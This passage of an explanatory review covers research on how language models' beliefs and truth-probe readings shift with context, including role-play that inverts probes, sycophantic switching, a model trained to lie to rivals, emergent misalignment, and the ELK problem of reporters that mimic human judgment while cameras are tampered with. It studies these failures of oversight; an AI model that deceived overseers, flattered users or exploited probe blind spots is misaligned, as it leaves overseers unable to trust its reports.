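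γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

Here x ranges over all the other statements that the model doesn't treat as false, and t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements it treats as true. Dies and colleagues estimated Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". If a belief's probability stayed above t for 88 of 100 values of x, its stability would be 0.88.

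Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. They suggest that definitions are less stable than city locations because definitions are more ambiguous, but they attribute the low stability of medical statements to the specialized knowledge those statements require. Lower stability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a word has several accepted meanings. The figures also depend on the probe and on the set of statements in each subject.

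The conditions don't isolate a change of convention either. A typical example might be "Given that the city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates, the city of Surat is located in India", where Norminsk and Jamoates are invented names. Such a condition gives no reason to change one's mind about Surat. A study of conventions would need conditions like "in American usage" or "in this contract", and the researchers would have to know which definitions each one should change.

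Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts behavior. They paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, then had a simulated user disagree with each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small. Only 11 were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below. The measure of movement counts gains in confidence as well as losses, so it doesn't show how often a model gave in.

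They avoid treating stability as a virtue. A model may abandon an answer because the answer is fragile or because new information exposed a mistake, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases. A false belief that no evidence could change would also be highly stable.

### Do views shift as conversations grow longer?

People often use a model for hours on one task, and the text it reads and writes during that time can affect its later answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after four activities. In debates and persuasion, two models discussed a moral dilemma or whether to comply with a potentially unsafe request. In reading and research, a model studied texts by or about political figures and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The table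 shows how often three of the models changed their stated view.

| Activity | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 24.9% | not tested |
| Persuasion with information | 72.7% | 27.2% | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Research | 1.7% | 10.6% | 10.8% |

These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In the persuasion tests, the models' stated views changed within the first few rounds, while their choices of action kept changing over ten rounds. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts when the texts were conservative, whereas progressive texts usually produced a shift early or not at all.

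A changed view is not always a failure here, because the persuader may have given a good argument. Moral and political questions also often have no agreed answer to check the new view against. Some shifts may have been improvements. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the unsafe requests and was then likely to persuade the other model that they were harmful.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether relevant information in the texts caused the political shifts. In one experiment, Grok 4 changed its stance on 90% of questions after reading conservative texts. Hiding the 200 sentences most closely related to each question left the figure at 90%. The researchers infer that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. But showing Grok 4 only those 200 sentences also produced a shift of 90%, so either those sentences or the rest of the text was enough. The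 rest of a long book would also still contain relevant passages, so hiding 200 sentences doesn't rule out an effect of specific information.

Alternatively, the model may treat the text as a cue to whose view it should express. The mixture formula predicts this, because text that follows a conservative book is more likely to be conservative. Researchers could test it by asking each survey question from a conservative standpoint, from a progressive standpoint, and with no standpoint named, both before and after the reading. If only the answers with no standpoint named changed, the reading would have altered the model's default standpoint, much as a chemistry textbook might alter its default sign for W. If the answers from both named standpoints changed too, the model would have revised its account of what conservatives and progressives think, which a change of default could not explain.

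## What do context-dependent answers mean for oversight?

People who oversee a model want to notice when it gives a false answer, even on subjects they can't check. This is harder when the right answer depends on the context. If a model writes that W is positive in one conversation and negative in another, the convention may have changed, the model may have made a mistake, or it may have written something that its activations represent as false. The answer alone often doesn't show which explanation is right, so some researchers hope to use truth probes, classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

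### Can a truth probe follow a change of context?

The most favorable evidence comes from statements whose truth doesn't depend on context. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and chemical elements, and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where success meant only beating chance. With another Llama model, probes trained on statements also worked on answers to questions. Probes found almost nothing in a model with random weights, so the pattern wasn't simply a product of the probing method.

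In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a probe's readings change as a conversation goes on. They recorded the activations of Gemma 3 27B as it processed each possible answer to a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. A positive total means that the probe scores true answers higher than false ones overall, and a negative total means the reverse.

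The experiment began with a game in which a user announces that it is opposite day and the model answers two questions with the opposite of the truth. A probe trained on ordinary prompts then rated the false answers to new science questions as true. But opposite day is a convention, so a player who answers "yes" when asked whether sound travels through a vacuum correctly tells the other player that it doesn't. The probe may therefore have rated the answers by what they mean under the rules of the game.

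The researchers added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data and labeled the answers by the ordinary facts, so that the probe would learn to ignore the game. They then tested it on two role-plays, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still rated generic science facts correctly throughout both conversations, but its ratings flipped for questions about the conversation's topic. The chakra conversation is the clearer test because nobody knows for certain what the true answers about consciousness are.

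The inversion seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched with the speaker. Two science-fiction stories, one about a civilization inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect, even though the conversation presented them as the model's own writing. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion. The researchers tested only a few conversations and repeated only the opposite-day result in a model from another family. They also read the activations after the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal influences what a model writes.

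An overseer might check that a probe still works late in a conversation by asking the model a few science questions. The probe would pass even if its readings on the topic under discussion had inverted.

Text in the prompt can also change how a model represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models to support or refute a statement, and took the difference between the activations for the true and the false response. They then measured how far the direction of this difference turned when they added a relevant passage to the prompt. The directions with and without a passage were almost at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle ones, but never identical. Passages that contradicted the model's parametric knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. This gap may be partly due to length, since the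 contradicting passages averaged 82 words and the agreeing ones 51.

### Speaking as a person from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) covers ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, it includes statements now known to be false that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

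They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt these characters in several ways. A prompt alone made it identify as the character every time but hardly changed a truth probe's readings. The table compares three kinds of further training. In the first column of figures, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
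|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and also trains the model on descriptions of itself in that character. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it harmful in general. The emergent misalignment row isn't directly comparable with the others because it involves no historical character and its statements include denials of atrocities. The +0.12 is uncertain because the paper gives the same figure for a different comparison.

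Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow. A model trained on 300 answers spoke fluently as a character, but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. When a statement was true and the character would have accepted it, the model defended it 65% of the time.

The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have written it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. This training raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, when the model wasn't playing anyone. That is well above the score of the average false statement.

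Role-play may have inverted the readings in one study and barely moved them in the other because Lampinen and colleagues asked about claims the model had just been making, whereas a prompt to play Darwin doesn't mention the aether. The two teams also used different models and probes, which could explain the difference too. A useful follow-up would have the model defend the aether over several turns as Darwin, then apply both teams' measurements to the same statements.

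In the Darwin case, an overseer should be reassured if the probe's reading stays the same, because light doesn't need an aether, whoever is speaking. An unchanged reading would be a fault in the case of W, because "W is positive when a gas expands" becomes false when the conversation turns from physics to chemistry, and the reading should change too.

### Which kinds of truth share a direction?

If a model represented every kind of truth in the same way, one probe could cover them all. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

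- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level;
- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises;
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
- ethical, such as telling a jury the correct information.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. The result for fictional statements is the most encouraging for conventions, because a statement about Frodo's journey is true only within a story. But no statement in the set was true in one story and false in another, so the result doesn't show that a probe's score for a statement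 would change with the story.

The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of which was sycophancy. To test for it, the researchers had a model answer a science question, then gave it the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. But it can be reasonable to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject, so some of these switches may have been honest, and a probe would have been right not to flag those.

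In the second test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expected false statements, and the researchers counted true ones as lies. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that tracked truth should score close to 0 on this test, while one that tracked what the user expected should score close to 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither, so the probes probably responded to a mixture of the two.

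A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lying together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a general direction for truth exists alongside more specialized ones, and that training on a single kind of statement often misses it. They could predict how well a probe trained on one kind would do on another from the similarity of the two probes' directions, a and b:

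similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

The matrix Σ records how activations vary in the test data, so directions in which they hardly vary have little effect on the measure. The measure explained 98% of the variation in performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine, which leaves out Σ. However, the measure doesn't help with a completely new kind of statement, because researchers need labeled examples of that kind to find the second direction.

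The model may also make no use of the general direction, even though researchers can read it. Adding this direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model made correct answers to factual questions slightly less probable relative to wrong ones, while most of the specialized directions had the opposite effect.

### What the training examples cannot separate

Suppose researchers train a probe on physics problems, using the statement "W is positive". The statement could be true by the physics convention, true by whichever convention is in use, or what the user expects to read. The table shows when each holds.

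| Problem | True by the physics convention | True by the convention in use | What the user expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, gas expands | yes | yes | yes |
| Physics, gas is compressed | no | no | no |
| Chemistry, gas expands | yes | no | no |
| Physics, gas expands, but the user thinks it was compressed | yes | yes | no |

If the training examples all resemble the first two rows, the three columns are identical, so training a probe on any of them gives the same probe, however many examples there are. Its readings on chemistry problems could follow any of the columns, and a high score on more physics problems wouldn't show which. The third row distinguishes the physics convention from the convention in use. The fourth distinguishes the convention in use from the user's expectation, which matters most to an overseer worried about flattery.

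In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the other number to a rival. The true number is therefore always the required answer with allies and never with rivals. A probe trained only on allies could be detecting either the truth or the required answer, and its AUROCs for the two on rivals must add up to exactly 1.

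In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to answer every rival falsely, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true number was still recoverable from them. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the number, the probe may only have been reading a copy of it. Training the second probe also required labeled examples of deception, which an overseer may not have.

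Jayabahu found a related problem in comparisons between prompts. Training a new probe for each of 14 prompts gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The lowest scores made it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single fixed probe gave 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14 prompts, so most of the apparent difference came from retraining the probe. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

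Training a probe on mixed examples helps only with the distinctions those examples contain. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in their probe's training, but its readings still inverted during the role-plays. For the sign of W, researchers would need examples of the cases in all four rows of the table, and none of these studies has trained a probe on such a set.

### In whose concepts should a model answer?

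A probe can only classify statements that someone has put into words. Overseers also need to ask open questions and understand the answers, which is difficult if a system represents the world in concepts the overseers don't have. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a system that predicts what cameras will show. People use its predictions to choose plans that lead to good-looking footage, but some of those plans would tamper with the cameras. The system's internal state may contain information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show.

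*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, introduced that work and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's picture of the world and a human's. One idea is to train a second system, called a reporter, to answer people's questions by reading the first system's internal state. Christiano and colleagues worry that training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" converts what the first system represents into human concepts. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the "human simulator" translates only the observations and fills in the rest as a human would.

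The center's standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera. The question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

| What the first system predicts | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond on pedestal | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | diamond on pedestal | no | yes |

The system has an internal state s, from which it predicts footage o(s). The direct translator answers from c(s), where c converts the state into human concepts. The human simulator answers from h(o(s)), where h maps footage to what a person would conclude from it. If two states lead to the same predicted footage, the human simulator must give the same answer to every question about them.

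People can label training examples only when they know what happened, and in those cases the two reporters usually agree. This is the same problem as in the first two rows of the sign table, except that the columns are now "true" and "what a person would believe". Training may even favor the human simulator, because c could be very complicated to learn.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to obtain the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. *ELK prize results* describes the proposals and gives a counterexample to each main approach. One approach rewards a reporter whose answers change when the predicted events change, since the human simulator misses the theft. But a reporter could score well by choosing at random among the events that fit the footage. Another approach penalizes sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose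 a thief raises a fake picture in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until the movement falls between two frames. The human simulator's answer would then jump from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing about the theft had changed. This approach fails if small changes in the system's state can stand for large changes in the world, just as inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse its meaning.

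The center was looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so these counterexamples show only that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work. The proposals might still work on real systems. The center's later article, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

A more recent kind of reporter is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that, on some tasks, these descriptions add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original input. A test of a reporter should therefore include questions that nobody could answer from the input alone.

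The translation c is much harder for some conventions than for others. To convert between the two forms of the first law of thermodynamics, it only has to reverse the sign of W. No exact translation exists between quantum mechanics and the Bohr atom, so even an honest reporter has to decide what to leave out.

### When a simplified answer hides the problem

Suppose a laboratory manager who learned about atoms at school is reviewing a report on hydrogen. The report gives the lowest energy as −13.6 electronvolts and the orbital angular momentum in that state as zero. The manager asks a model to check both values and keep the explanation simple.

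If the model answers within the Bohr account, it correctly confirms the energy, since quantum mechanics gives the same value. But it also says that the electron circles the nucleus with one unit of angular momentum, so the angular momentum of zero must be a mistake. This matches the diagram in school textbooks, so the manager has no reason to doubt it and rejects a correct result. If the manager's approval were used to train the model, the training would reward the wrong answer.

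The model could have avoided this outcome, even given the manager's limited background, by writing that zero is correct and that the school picture of an orbit gives the right energy but the wrong angular momentum. That answer uses only ideas the manager already has, and it includes the one fact that affects the decision, which is where the simplified account fails.

An overseer who saw only the question about energy couldn't tell a model that simplifies carefully from one that repeats whatever the manager expects, but the question about angular momentum distinguishes them. Good test questions for simplified answers are therefore those on which the simplified and advanced accounts disagree and the overseer already knows which is right.

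### Is a simplified answer a lie?

Many philosophers define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not the speaker means to deceive anyone. By that definition, a teacher who presents the Bohr atom as fact is lying. In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) tested whether ordinary people agree.

In their main story, John teaches physics at a summer camp and tells the children that electrons travel in circular orbits, though he knows this is false. Some participants read that he thought a better account would confuse the children, while others read that he wanted to deceive them. The researchers wrote similar pairs of stories about evolution, the solar system and Newton's laws, and ran two experiments with about 60 people in each group.

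| Explanation | Called it lying, good intention | Called it lying, intention to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr atom | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| Evolution | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Circular orbits of planets | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| Newton's laws | 36.7% | 78.0% |

Intention clearly affected participants' judgments, even though the teacher's explanation was the same in both versions of the Bohr story. A third experiment added a version that didn't state the teacher's intention. Participants judged that teacher about as leniently as the well-meaning one, so they seem to assume by default that a teacher means well.

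The figures may understate how many people would call a knowingly false explanation a lie. In the first experiment, about a third of those who read about good intentions did not accept that the teacher knew his explanation was false, even though the story said so. The main effects were similar without these participants.

The story about planets is the most useful for judging models. More than half of the participants said the teacher was lying, even when the teacher meant well. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest this is because the truth would have been just as easy to explain, since "elliptical" is barely harder to understand than "circular". People may accept a false simplification only when it spares the listener real difficulty.

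It is unclear whether people would judge a model as they judge a teacher, and it is disputed whether a model has intentions in the relevant sense. An overseer is also in a different position from a pupil, because a later course will probably correct what John said, while the laboratory manager has to accept or reject the report now. Whatever people call the model's answer, oversight has failed if it leads to the wrong decision.

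Gaszczyk and Krogulska also consider the defense that John silently means "according to the Bohr model". They reject it partly because the children can't know that he means this. A language model can avoid the problem by including those words in its answer.

### Which practical measures have evidence behind them?

Stating the convention in the prompt is the measure with the best evidence. The strongest models almost always follow a redefinition they are given, and the source's own definition fixed most errors on invented vocabularies. The exact wording can matter. Wu and Xiao compared original glossary entries from Reddit communities with a model's paraphrases of them. The originals fixed 243 errors and made 9 correct answers wrong, while the paraphrases fixed 171 and made 58 wrong. Original wording also did better than paraphrases for the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. However,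 many of the answer keys for these two sources were doubtful, and paraphrases did nearly as well as the originals on the invented vocabularies. Even so, copying the original wording takes little effort, and Wu and Xiao advise keeping each definition together with its source, its scope and any clauses it refers to.

Stating the convention works only if someone knows it is needed. A model's confidence gives little warning that a definition is missing, so users can't rely on low confidence as a sign that they need to supply one.

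The second measure is to have the model declare the convention it is using. "W = +40 J, where W is the work done by the gas" lets a chemist convert the value. The evidence for this measure is mostly indirect. Miao and colleagues found that asking models to work out a user's background before answering made the stronger ones much better at choosing local units. But a model that lacks a definition can only declare its own guess. When DeepSeek V4 Flash explained the redefined words for itself, its accuracy barely changed. In that case, the declaration helps only if the reader knows enough to see that the declared meaning is wrong.

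A model's declaration may also not match what it does. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues' small model usually named the right year but seldom chose verb tenses to match it. An overseer should therefore check the model's working against the convention it declared.

The third measure is to check answers against the full source. In the distribution agreement that Wu and Xiao describe, a reviewer who sees only the clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks would approve the wrong answer, because it fits that clause. The reviewer, and any second model that checks the answer, also needs the definition given elsewhere in the contract. Making a model rely more heavily on the passages it already has doesn't solve this. Wu and Xiao tried one such technique on 1,200 contract questions with a small open model, and accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

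That study included no test of a reviewer or a model that could search the whole document, so the value of full checks is partly an inference from the experiments that supplied the definitions. In those experiments, definitions alone fixed only about half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on contracts, so a check may also have to follow references to other clauses and attachments.

Full checks take time, so it helps to know where errors are likely. Wu and Xiao estimated the difficulty of 6,529 contract questions from how little probability a small open model gave to the correct answer. GPT-5.6 Terra got 1% of the easiest group wrong and 52% of the hardest. The two hardest groups contained 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors, so reviewing them first would find errors nearly three times as fast as choosing questions at random. The method needs an answer key, so it can guide the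 review of test questions but not of new answers.

Many questions have no single source that settles the convention. A contract can define "Trademarks", but the physics of an expanding gas doesn't determine whether W means work done by the gas or on it. In such cases, the overseer has to rely on the convention the user states or the model declares, and can then check the calculation against it.
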